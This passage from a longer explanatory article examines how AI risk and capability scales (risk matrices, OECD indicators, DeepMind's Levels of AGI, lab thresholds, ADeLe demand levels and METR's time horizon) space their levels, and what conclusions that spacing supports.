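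The two axes of this chart overlap because the chance of reaching level 3, which is plotted on one axis, is also part of the expected severity plotted on the other. By the formula above, expected severity on the 1 to 5 scale is 1 plus the sum of the chances of reaching each of levels 2 to 5. In MIT FutureTech's example, this is 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55, where 0.50 is the chance of reaching level 3. A risk that is high on one axis will therefore tend to be high on the other, and this should not count as independent confirmation that the risk is serious.

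The best-known criticism of matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He showed that a matrix can give a higher priority to the smaller of two risks. On the MIT rubric, for instance, an 11% chance of 1.1 million deaths is catastrophic and a 19% chance of 900,000 deaths is severe. If both chances are in the same likelihood band, the first risk gets the higher priority, although its expected death toll is 121,000 and the second's is 171,000. Cox also showed that when more likely risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that choosing at random would work better.

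One reply is that badly spaced axes cause much of the trouble. In 2012, E. S. Levine argued for logarithmic axes. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the bands on both axes grow by the same factor, moving up one level of severity and down one level of likelihood leaves expected harm roughly unchanged. The user can then add the two level numbers, and cells with the same total have about the same priority.

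This limits the errors but does not remove them. If each band spans a factor of five on both axes, two risks in the same cell can still differ by up to a factor of 25 in expected harm. Such a matrix would be too coarse to rank the top risks in the Delphi results, because the chances of catastrophe for the experts' five most severe risks all fall within one of the National Risk Register's likelihood bands, which runs from 5% to 25%.

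## Named capability levels: the OECD, Google DeepMind and the laboratories' thresholds

The MIT rubric ties most of its levels to deaths, dollars or numbers of people. Scales of AI capability rarely have such a quantity to count, so their designers usually describe the levels in words, compare them with human performance, or define them by the precautions a system should trigger.

### Nine scales with a human at the top

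In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. The nine scales, each with five levels, cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The project also drafted a scale for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the beta.

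A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the OECD's scales, according to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The work took five years and ended with a review by 25 other researchers in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 means performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The experts used formal tests where they could find them and their own judgement elsewhere, mostly at the upper levels.

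A rating is the highest level at which some AI system performs reliably, so it describes leading systems rather than typical ones. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none were at level 5. The experts rated vision at level 3, the highest level with robust performance.

As of November 2024, the experts placed AI at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for the other five abilities. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges that this clustering results indirectly from how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what it had not yet achieved on the upper ones. If they rewrote the scales from scratch after a few years of rapid progress, they might well put AI at levels 2 and 3 again.

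The ratings are also old. The experts considered an early "reasoning" model, the preview of OpenAI's o1, but not the models that followed it. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but its February paper on future scenarios still used the 2024 ratings.

### What fixes the gaps

The language scale has six dimensions. The table paraphrases three of them from the OECD level descriptions.

| Level | Use of language | Range of languages | Knowledge |
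|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords | One | None |
| 2 | Produces grammatical text | Those with the most data | One collection of texts |
| 3 | Gets meanings right reliably | A variety | Several collections |
| 4 | Interprets context | Highly diverse, including some with little data | The whole web |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour | Any, learned from small datasets | The world in real time |

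Each column of the table puts the levels in order but doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. Counting the languages a system handles at each level would give the steps a size, but steps that are even in languages may not be even in knowledge. The OECD says that "clear qualitative differences" mark the levels, but two such differences can both be important without being equally large.

The scale combines six dimensions, so some systems also don't fit any single level. The experts thought large language models were on the threshold between levels 2 and 3, because the models had most of the level 3 abilities but reasoned poorly and made things up. The experts rated them at level 3, but could have rated them at level 2 if they had given reasoning more weight.

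The scales also place similar abilities at different levels. According to the OECD, AI stops making things up at level 5 of the knowledge scale, and critical thinking also appears at level 5 of the language scale, but critical evaluation of one's own knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD says future versions may need to harmonise these levels.

The scales also differ in the people they compare AI with. On the creativity scale, the step from level 4 to level 5 goes from matching the general population to matching world-class creators. On the vision scale, it goes from close to human performance in the tasks a system can do to ordinary human vision. The OECD lists the choice between average and expert baselines as something it still has to clarify.

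Reference examples could help show what the levels mean, but some are puzzling. For metacognition, the level 5 example is an assistant that has to find and email a file whose name refers to an eclipse, while the level 2 example is a week's shopping on a limited budget, with substitutions that suit the customer. The file task may demand more self-monitoring than it appears to, since the assistant has to decide when a name is similar enough and when to give up. Still, a rater who compared new tasks with these two examples could easily reverse the order of the levels.

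### Subtracting one level from another

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) gives hypothetical scores for 2030 and subtracts the current ratings from them. If progress continues at its recent pace, problem solving and metacognition each rise by 2 levels and the other seven abilities by 1. If progress accelerates, three abilities rise by 3 levels. The paper records some changes as less than 1, as if distances within a level could be measured.

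These scores are shorthand for the descriptions that might fit AI in 2030. They do not show that problem solving would advance twice as much as language, because that comparison requires the levels on each scale to be evenly spaced and both scales to use the same unit.

Averages across the nine abilities would have the same problem. The paper describes two variations on a future in which progress stalls. In one, AI gets better at solving narrow problems such as coding, and its problem-solving score rises from 2 to 3. In the other, AI gets better at monitoring its own work, so it can carry out simple computer tasks by itself, and its metacognition score rises from 2 to 3. The OECD does not average the scores, but doing so would give both futures 2.56, up from 2.44. The equal averages would mean equal progress only if the two steps were equally large.

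The scores also don't distinguish between degrees of ability above the human level. The paper gives superintelligence a score of ">5" on seven abilities, which could mean slightly or vastly better than people. Including such a score in an average requires an assumption about how far above 5 it lies.

The OECD also plans to rate the abilities that each occupation requires and calculate how far AI's current levels are from them. The order of the levels is enough to determine whether AI meets every requirement of a job, but not which of two jobs is further from automation. One job might require language one level above what AI can do, and another might require manipulation two levels above, but the one step in language could be harder than the two in manipulation.

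### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind first published *Levels of AGI* in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. The paper instead rates a system by comparing its performance with that of people who have the relevant skill. A Competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. At the top level, as quoted by the OECD, a system "outperforms 100% of humans".

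Percentiles come with numbers, so we can calculate the steps. Write $p$ for the share of skilled adults whom a system matches or beats. If ability follows a normal curve, the system's distance above the median, in standard deviations, is

$$z=\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the function that Thurstone used for crimes. Alternatively, we can ask how rare such ability is. One skilled adult in $N$ performs at this level or better, where

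$$N=\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

| Level | Percentile | Standard deviations above the median | Step | One skilled adult in... | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th | 0 | | 2 | |
| Expert | 90th | 1.28 | 1.3 | 10 | 5 |
| Virtuoso | 99th | 2.33 | 1.0 | 100 | 10 |

The steps between the three levels get smaller when measured in standard deviations and larger when measured in rarity. If a system reached the levels one year apart, its progress would have slowed in standard deviations and sped up in rarity, although its results and the people it competed with would be the same in both cases.

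Google DeepMind's levels are unevenly spaced, whether measured in standard deviations or in rarity. The Virtuoso level is set at the 99th percentile. Equal steps in standard deviations would put it at about the 99.5th, and multiplying rarity by the same factor at each step would put it at the 98th.

The sizes of the steps depend on the curve we assume, as with Thurstone's distances between crimes. Suppose we measure ability by the amount of good work a person produces, and a few people produce far more than the rest. If the logarithm of output follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, someone at the 90th percentile produces 3.6 times as much as the median person, and someone at the 99th produces 10.2 times as much. The second step is then larger than the first, at 6.6 times the median output compared with 2.6.

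The top level is harder still to place, because its distance from the others depends on how many people have the skill. A rough estimate puts the best of $N$ people at the one-in-$N$ point of the distribution. If 1,000 people practise a rare craft, the best of them is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the last step is 0.8, the smallest on the scale. If a million people practise it, the best is about 4.8 above the median and the last step is 2.4, the largest. These figures also assume that the normal curve holds far into its tail, where there are few people to check it against.

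The OECD objects that such definitions are abstract and hard to measure in practice. This is a fair objection at the upper levels, because if researchers test 100 skilled adults, the 99th percentile depends on the scores of the best one or two. The OECD prefers to treat level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This avoids percentiles but doesn't settle which humans AI has to match, because the scales sometimes refer to an average person and sometimes to an exceptional one.

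Rarity is easy to understand because it is a count of people. It suits questions about how scarce a skill will remain once AI has it. Standard deviations suit questions about differences in ability, provided there is independent reason to think ability follows the assumed curve.

### Levels that trigger precautions

AI companies also use named levels to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

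If such a threshold is too low, developers pay for safeguards they don't need and users lose access to useful systems, while if it is too high, the safeguards arrive after the danger. A company can justify its choice of threshold by explaining what a system just above it could do that a system just below it couldn't, and why that calls for the extra precautions. It doesn't have to show that the step from High to Critical is as large as the step from harmless to High, because no decision depends on comparing the two.

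Averaging these levels across areas can hide a Critical capability. Suppose an evaluator counts a capability below High as 0, High as 1 and Critical as 2. A system that is Critical in cybersecurity and below High in biology averages 1, and so does a system that is High in both. But the first system needs the precautions for Critical cyber capabilities whatever its level in biology. Renumbering the levels would not solve this, because an average lets a low level in one area offset a high level in another.

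The dates on which systems cross the thresholds also do not give a rate of progress, because they depend on where the company set the thresholds and how it allows for errors in testing. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety buffers, which put a borderline system into the higher category. The buffers would be larger where measurement is less certain and at higher levels of risk.

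This is sensible for safety, but it distorts the timeline. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous capability has thresholds at 50 and 80 points, and evaluators subtract buffers of 5 and 15, so precautions start at 45 and 65. If the capability grows by 10 points a year, it takes three years to go from the first threshold to the second, but only two to go from the first set of precautions to the second. If better tests later allowed smaller buffers, the time between precautions would lengthen even though the capability was growing at the same speed.

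### Capability or expected harm

Caputo and colleagues set out proposals from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They call for a common standard for risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm with precautions fixed in advance. There might be four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". They say the number of tiers and the cut-offs between them should depend on how much risk society tolerates, so they do not try to space the tiers evenly.

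The cut-offs still say something about how much worse one harm is than another. In the group's illustration, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. Suppose the tiers depend only on likelihood multiplied by severity. Write $m$ for the severity of the insignificant harm, $s$ for that of the serious one and $c$ for a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable. Then

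$$0.85m<c<0.95m \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01s<c<0.05s,$$

so $s$ must be between 17 and 95 times $m$. That seems low if the insignificant harm is a small fraud and the serious one is a disaster. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a regulator can't choose cut-offs for different harms independently and still claim to be sorting them by expected harm.

Most companies have based their thresholds on capability evaluations, which test what a system can do. These tests are relatively simple to run and don't require the company to estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. Those estimates can be very uncertain. Suppose an AI system raises the chance that a cyberattack on a hospital succeeds from 1% to 3%, and that a successful attack costs \$10 million. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, the system adds \$200 million of expected damage. If there are only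 10, it adds \$2 million. The capability is the same in both cases, and the company may have no good way to predict the number of attempts.

Caputo and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from this dependence. They argue that the public can't learn from a capability test how much risk it is accepting, because the harm also depends on who uses the system, how well the targets defend themselves and whether the safeguards hold. Test results also set only a lower bound on what a system can do, since a better method might draw out more, and tests can miss dangers in systems with very uneven abilities. A new group of skilled attackers, or a new way around the safeguards, can make an existing system more dangerous even if its capabilities stay the same. Tiers based on expected harm could account for such changes.

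Expected harm also has a practical advantage. If a company knows how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a given loss, it can compare that reduction with the safeguard's cost and with the effects of other safeguards. It can't do this if it knows only that the safeguard moves a system from Critical to High. Governments could also add up the expected losses from several companies' systems, after allowing for interactions between them, whereas adding up the systems' capability levels would be meaningless.

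The group accepts that this often can't be done yet. It thinks cybersecurity is a promising place to start, because past attacks are on record and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. It considers severity hard to estimate for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. It therefore recommends quantitative estimates where possible, written scenarios where estimates aren't possible, and capability levels only where scenarios also fail. In a tier based on scenarios, the top level would be the full disaster and the lower levels partial versions of it.

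The two positions are compatible, since a company can use a model of harm to decide where to set a capability threshold and then use capability tests to decide whether a system has crossed it. The threshold would be easy to apply, and outsiders could examine why the company chose it. But the company would have to revise it whenever the number of attackers or the strength of defences changed.

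## Levels set by how many people could do the task: the ADeLe scales

Google DeepMind's percentile levels compare an AI system with people who already have the relevant skill. Setting levels by how many people in the general population can do a task could put chemistry, logic and reading on matching scales, because a task that one person in a thousand can do would get the same level in every subject. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, presents a set of scales based on this idea. A preprint of the same name (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) explains how the levels are spaced.

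### Rating the tasks before the systems

The method is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. Researchers first rate each task's demands on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5+. Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is ("atypicality") and how long it takes ("volume"). Each level has a written description and three example tasks.

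Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. A model's ability is the level at which a logistic curve fitted to these points reaches 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science, so it should correctly answer about half the questions at that level and more of the easier ones.

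Most questions place demands on several scales. To isolate one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions whose level on that scale is at least as high as their level on any other. This left 3,785 questions for Llama's natural science curve, and Llama answered 62% of them correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times in this set would lower that average below 40%, but Llama's ability score would still be 4.3.

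The scales can explain results that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model correctly answered 90.5% of the questions in the mathematical benchmark GSM8K, but only 13.3% in OlymMATH Hard. In Nature, Zhou and colleagues put the model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning at 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. On these scales, a typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0, while OlymMATH Hard demands around 4 and sometimes 5. This explanation depends only on the order of the levels, because all that matters is whether the model's ability is above or below the demand.

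### Ten times rarer at each level

The spacing comes from the knowledge scales, whose levels roughly follow the stages of schooling. In chemistry, for example, a level 0 task would need no knowledge of the subject. A level 1 task might be to say what melting ice turns into, a level 2 task to give the chemical formula of water, and a level 3 task to write a balanced equation. A level 4 task might be to explain why a reaction gives one product instead of another, and a level 5 task might require something that only a specialist would know.

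Zhou and colleagues looked at statistics on how many people reach each stage of education and considered how much people specialise as they advance. They concluded that roughly one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level $l$, and used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

The preprint also gives a more exact rule, based on samples of $10^l$ people. At least one person should succeed in at least 95% of such samples. If $p$ is the share of people who can do the task and $n = 10^l$, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, so the rule requires

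$$1-(1-p)^n\ge 0.95, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p\ge 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{10^l}.$$

The approximation is good from level 2 upwards. Each extra level therefore lowers the required success rate by a factor of ten.

Zhou and colleagues define a task's level as the highest $l$ that meets this condition, but there is no highest one. If a sample of 100 people nearly always includes someone who can do the task, a sample of 1,000 is even more likely to include one. The definition works if "lowest" replaces "highest", and it then agrees well with the rule of thumb.

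| Level | Stage of schooling | Rule of thumb | Success rate under the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 None | | | 95% or more |
| 1 Very low | Elementary | Everyone | 26% to 95% |
| 2 Low | Middle | 1 in 10 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 Intermediate | High school | 1 in 100 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 High | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ Very high | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 | Under 0.03% |

Education statistics alone cannot justify the factor of ten, since far more than one person in a thousand has an undergraduate degree. If so few people can do the tasks at the upper levels, it must be mostly because people specialise and forget. Suppose one person in ten has a degree, one graduate in twenty studied the relevant subject, and one in five of those can still answer the question. Then one person in 1,000 can answer it. If half of those who studied the subject can still answer, the figure is one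 in 400. The factor of ten is therefore a rough guess even for knowledge.

It is harder to justify for the other scales, which have no school stages to follow. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues suggest, only as an illustration, that the Sally-Anne test might be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children can do this by about the age of five, but the rule would reserve level 4 for tasks that at most 3 people in 1,000 can do. The example shows how easily a rater could call a demand "high" even though most people can meet it.

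The ADeLe researchers could have spaced some scales by counting something else, such as the steps in a chain of reasoning, but they decided against it because the resulting levels could not be compared with levels of chemistry. However, the levels of the volume scale are already meant to rise with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. If each level takes, say, three times as long as the one before, it doesn't follow that a tenth as many people can do the tasks at that level.

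### Can level 6 be double level 3?

Zhou and colleagues call these ratio scales and would like to say that a task at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. By their own rule, though, only one-thousandth as many people can do the level 6 task. The doubling could apply to the exponent, which rises from 3 to 6 if one person in $10^3$ can do the level 3 task and one in $10^6$ can do the level 6 task.

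Ratios between levels are meaningful only if level 0 means exactly that everyone succeeds, and the preprint is inconsistent about where zero is. Its rule of thumb puts a task that one person in ten can do at level 2. But it assigns level 1 to guessing the answer to a ten-option question, which one person in ten would also get right. Moving every level down by one leaves the gaps unchanged, but levels 6 and 3 become 5 and 2, so their ratio changes from 2 to 2.5.

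Zhou and colleagues also explain doubling through the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They say that the logarithm of the odds should halve when the level doubles. But if a system's ability is $\theta$ and its curve has steepness $a$, the logistic curve they fit gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a(\theta-l).$$

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3, so its log-odds of success are $1.3a$ at level 3 and $-1.7a$ at level 6. Doubling the level changes their sign instead of halving them. It halves them only if the lower level is a third of the system's ability. If every doubling halved the log-odds, they would never reach zero, so a system that succeeded more than half the time at level 1 would also do so at level 100.

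The logistic formula does support the weaker claim that the levels form an interval scale for a given system, if the curve fits that system well. Each extra level then lowers the log-odds by the same amount, $a$. Zhou and colleagues add that researchers usually treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. This may do little harm in some statistical analyses, but having more levels doesn't make the gaps between them equal.

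### What agreement and prediction can show

Five of the study's authors tested the rubrics by rating 50 questions on each scale, with three of them rating each question. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 if the ratings are identical and about 0 if they are as scattered as random choices. The index averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales. The raters then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a level for each question. Agreement between these levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on the same index.

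Random choices among six levels have a variance of $35/12$, or about 2.9. An index of 0.83 therefore implies a variance of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a level. This is good agreement about which description fits a question. But if successive levels differ by a factor of ten, 0.7 of a level is a factor of five in the number of people who could answer the question.

The raters' agreement is also not evidence for the factor of ten, because raters can agree on which description a question fits regardless of how many people could answer it. They could all agree that a question fits the description of level 4 even if one person in 50 can answer it.

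Prediction is a harder test. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method can predict how a model will do on new tasks and link the result to specific strengths and weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question text. The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

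| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On new benchmarks, the demand levels clearly outperform the fine-tuned model. The probabilities based on them are also more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. This is strong evidence that the levels capture some of what makes questions difficult for AI.

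The predictor's accuracy is no evidence about how the levels are spaced, because the predictor is a random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, which divide the questions by rules such as "logical reasoning above level 3", so renumbering the levels without changing their order would give the same predictions. A model such as logistic regression gives every step on a scale the same effect on the log-odds, so comparing its predictions with the forest's would be a better test of the spacing.

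The success curves could also provide some evidence of even spacing. In the psychometric models that Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend, researchers estimate the difficulty of a question from people's answers. ADeLe's rubric fixes the level in advance, so a good logistic fit would suggest that the steps are equal in log-odds. But Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to each curve, at level 20 with a success rate of zero, and give it half the total weight. The curves are also steep for attention and much flatter for knowledge of social science, so one level changes a model's odds of success by different amounts on the two scales.

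### Conclusions that depend on the spacing

Some of ADeLe's findings depend only on the order of the levels. For example, larger models have more knowledge, and models trained to reason at length do better at logic. However, Zhou and colleagues also report diminishing returns to size, which depends on the spacing of the levels too. They base this on two model families in which the largest model had little more ability than the second largest.

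Suppose three models of increasing size have abilities of 2, 3 and 3.5. The second gain in levels is half the first, so returns are diminishing. By the rule of thumb, the models can do tasks that one person in 10, one in 100 and about one in 316 can do. If we measure ability as 10, 100 and 316 instead, it rises by 90 and then by 216, so the same results show increasing returns.

The spacing also affects what ADeLe implies about benchmarks. In Nature, Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to a capability if its questions have an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. By this test, MedCalcBench, a benchmark of medical calculations, counts as sensitive to attention. Its average level for attention is 2.0, right at the cut-off, so a slightly smaller gap between levels 2 and 3 could change that result.

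### Checking the factor of ten against human tests

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked the spacing against human test results. Several of ADeLe's creators took part. They used text-only questions from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for younger pupils
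- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests
- UK Biobank, a health study in which 168,415 adults answered up to 13 reasoning questions in two minutes
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in the UK and US

None of these groups represents the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate success rates worldwide. For example, 19% of the PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. In the prompt, the researchers gave this figure, described the pupils and asked what percentage of people worldwide would succeed. They told the model to allow for differences in schooling, forgetting, health and ageing. Five language models answered up to 27 rewordings of each prompt.

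Nobody knows the true worldwide figures, so Romero and colleagues tested the models on a smaller problem. They gave each model the results of one subgroup, such as older participants or those from one country, and asked it to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the average error was between 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an average error of 6.8 points.

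On TIMSS, the models' errors were between 12 and 16 points, compared with 13 for the simple assumption. Their predictions also correlated less with the true results (0.53 to 0.71) than the simple assumption did (0.83). The averages may not be exactly comparable, but they give little reason to think the models helped. The correlation also varied widely between groups of countries, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the whole world. It was about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western countries, including the United States and Australia, and close to zero in a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia.

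Estimating the whole world's results is also a much larger extrapolation than using one subgroup's results to estimate those of everyone who took the same test. Romero and colleagues compared the models' worldwide estimates for UK Biobank with the participants' actual results and found an average difference of 18 points for one model and 41 for another. The two populations should differ, but at most one of these estimates of the difference can be right.

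Such errors matter most for difficult questions. Estimating 38% when the true figure is 50% changes a question's level by only about 0.1, but estimating 3% when the true figure is 15% changes it by 0.7.

### A different factor for every scale

Romero and colleagues convert each estimated success rate $p$ into an empirical level,

$$L=\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{10}}{p}.$$

Since $\sqrt{10}$ is about 3.2, this is nearly the same as the 95% rule. They then average the empirical levels of all the questions at each rubric level and fit a straight line through the averages. If each rubric level really is ten times as rare as the one below, the line has a slope of 1. If the slope is $m$, each level is $10^m$ times as rare, and they call this factor the base.

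The last column of the table shows how many people could do a level 4 task, calculated from the fitted lines. Under the original rule, in the form Romero and colleagues use, the figure would be one person in about 3,000 in every row.

| Scale | Base | Fit ($R^2$) | People who could do a level 4 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 0.65 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.86 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 | 1 in 2,000 |
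| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 0.98 | 1 in 60 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 0.12 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 | 1 in 27 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 0.43 | 1 in 22 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 0.67 | 1 in 70 |

If these figures are right, the scales are far from commensurate. Going from level 1 to level 5 in comprehension makes a task about 6.5 times as rare, a smaller change than going up one level in volume. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated, but with a base of 5.1 instead of 10, level 5 would be about 670 times as rare as level 1, instead of 10,000 times.

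There are good reasons to doubt the low bases, though. On a four-option question, people who guess are right 25% of the time, so the success rate should stay above about 25% and the empirical level between 0.5 and 1.1, whatever the rubric level. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple choice. A scale whose questions come mostly from such tests will look flat even if the rubric is well spaced. Test designers also have little use for questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer, so the data contain few tasks that could confirm the upper levels.

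Some of the fits are also poor. The line explains only 12% of the variation for atypicality. For understanding other minds, it slopes the wrong way, so higher levels appear easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples at levels 3 and 4.

The lines also count against the claim that the scales share a zero. Everyone should succeed at level 0 on every scale, but when the lines are extended to level 0, the one for spatial reasoning gives a success rate of about 4% and the one for volume gives an impossible 1,100%. The fits used only levels 1 to 5, so they may not apply at level 0, but in that case they can't establish that level 4 is twice level 2.

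Romero and colleagues report that, after recalibration, current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other capabilities. A possible reason appears in the table. On the original scales, a system with an ability of 4 in both knowledge and quantitative reasoning looked equally exceptional in both. After recalibration, it matches one person in 1,300 in knowledge but one in 27 in quantitative reasoning. Even fewer people can do a level 4 attention task, so the result also depends on how much lower the systems score on attention.

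Romero and colleagues can repair the scales by keeping the rubrics and converting the levels with the new bases, or by rewriting the rubrics. They suggest moving some attention and volume tasks to higher levels and filling the gaps, and moving some comprehension and spatial tasks down to make room for harder ones. Given the doubts about the data, rewriting the rubrics now could build extrapolation errors into them.

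### Equally rare and equally difficult

Even with perfect data, the scales would be comparable only in how few people could do a task. That number can be small because the task is difficult or because few people have had a reason to learn it. Iceland has about 400,000 people, or one in 20,000 of the world's population. Suppose every Icelander could answer a question about everyday life there, and nobody else could. The question would be at level 5, the same level as graduate-level physics.

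Rating tasks by how many people could do them is still useful for some comparisons, such as how hard it would be for an employer to replace an AI system with a person. It is less useful for judging how much a system has improved, because a language model may learn facts about Iceland much more easily than physics.

The choice of population can also change the spacing, because it can change some gaps between levels more than others. Suppose one person in 100 worldwide can answer a certain chemistry question and one in 1,000 can answer a harder one, while 90% of chemists can answer the first and 60% the second. Ten times as many people can answer the first question as the second, but only 1.5 times as many chemists can. The gap between two reading questions might be about the same in both groups. Romero and colleagues compare the choice of population with the choice of the metre, which is arbitrary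 but works once everyone adopts it. The comparison is only partly right, because switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted ADeLe's method to 18 capabilities needed at work, such as working memory and theory of mind (understanding what others think and want). As an intuitive guide, most adults should be able to meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority a level 5 demand, but the researchers do not specify a factor between levels. They define the levels within each capability, so level 4 means a high demand for working memory and for theory of mind alike, but no common unit makes the two demands equal.

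To judge whether an AI system suits a job, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability was for their work. They used the answers to weight the abilities of six AI systems and produce scores. They present the scores as a way to choose which uses of AI to try first, and say the scores do not test whether a system meets a fixed level of demand.

This avoids claiming that the levels match, but combining different capabilities into one score can reintroduce that assumption, as averaging the OECD's nine scales would. Prunty and colleagues also report that AI systems differed more across capabilities than across model families. If the rubric for one capability were stricter at every level, all the systems would score lower on it, and the differences across capabilities would change without any change in the systems.

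### Running out of people

ADeLe's original battery has very few good questions at level 5 or above. The most accurate of the 15 models, a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Some of the models' ability scores were above 5, so those scores depended on the shape of the fitted curve and the artificial point at level 20.

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second rubric for tasks rated 5+, which would extend the scale to 10+ without changing the existing levels. Under the 95% rule, a level 10 task has a success rate between 3 in 10 billion and 3 in a billion, so between 2 and 25 of the about 8 billion people alive could do it. At most two or three people could do a level 11 task, and quite possibly nobody could. Beyond that, counting people can't show whether one task is harder than another, so the steps would need some other unit.

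## Human working time as the ruler: METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures tasks by how long they take a person rather than by how many people can do them. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

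### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

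METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Each AI system then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

$$P=\sigma\big(\alpha(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

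Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $P$ is the system's chance of completing it. Fitting the curve gives $h$ and $\alpha$. When $t=h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and $P$ is 0.5, so $h$ is the time horizon. The steepness $\alpha$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Psychometricians use the same curve for ability and difficulty, but here difficulty is measured by how long humans take instead of being estimated from the answers.

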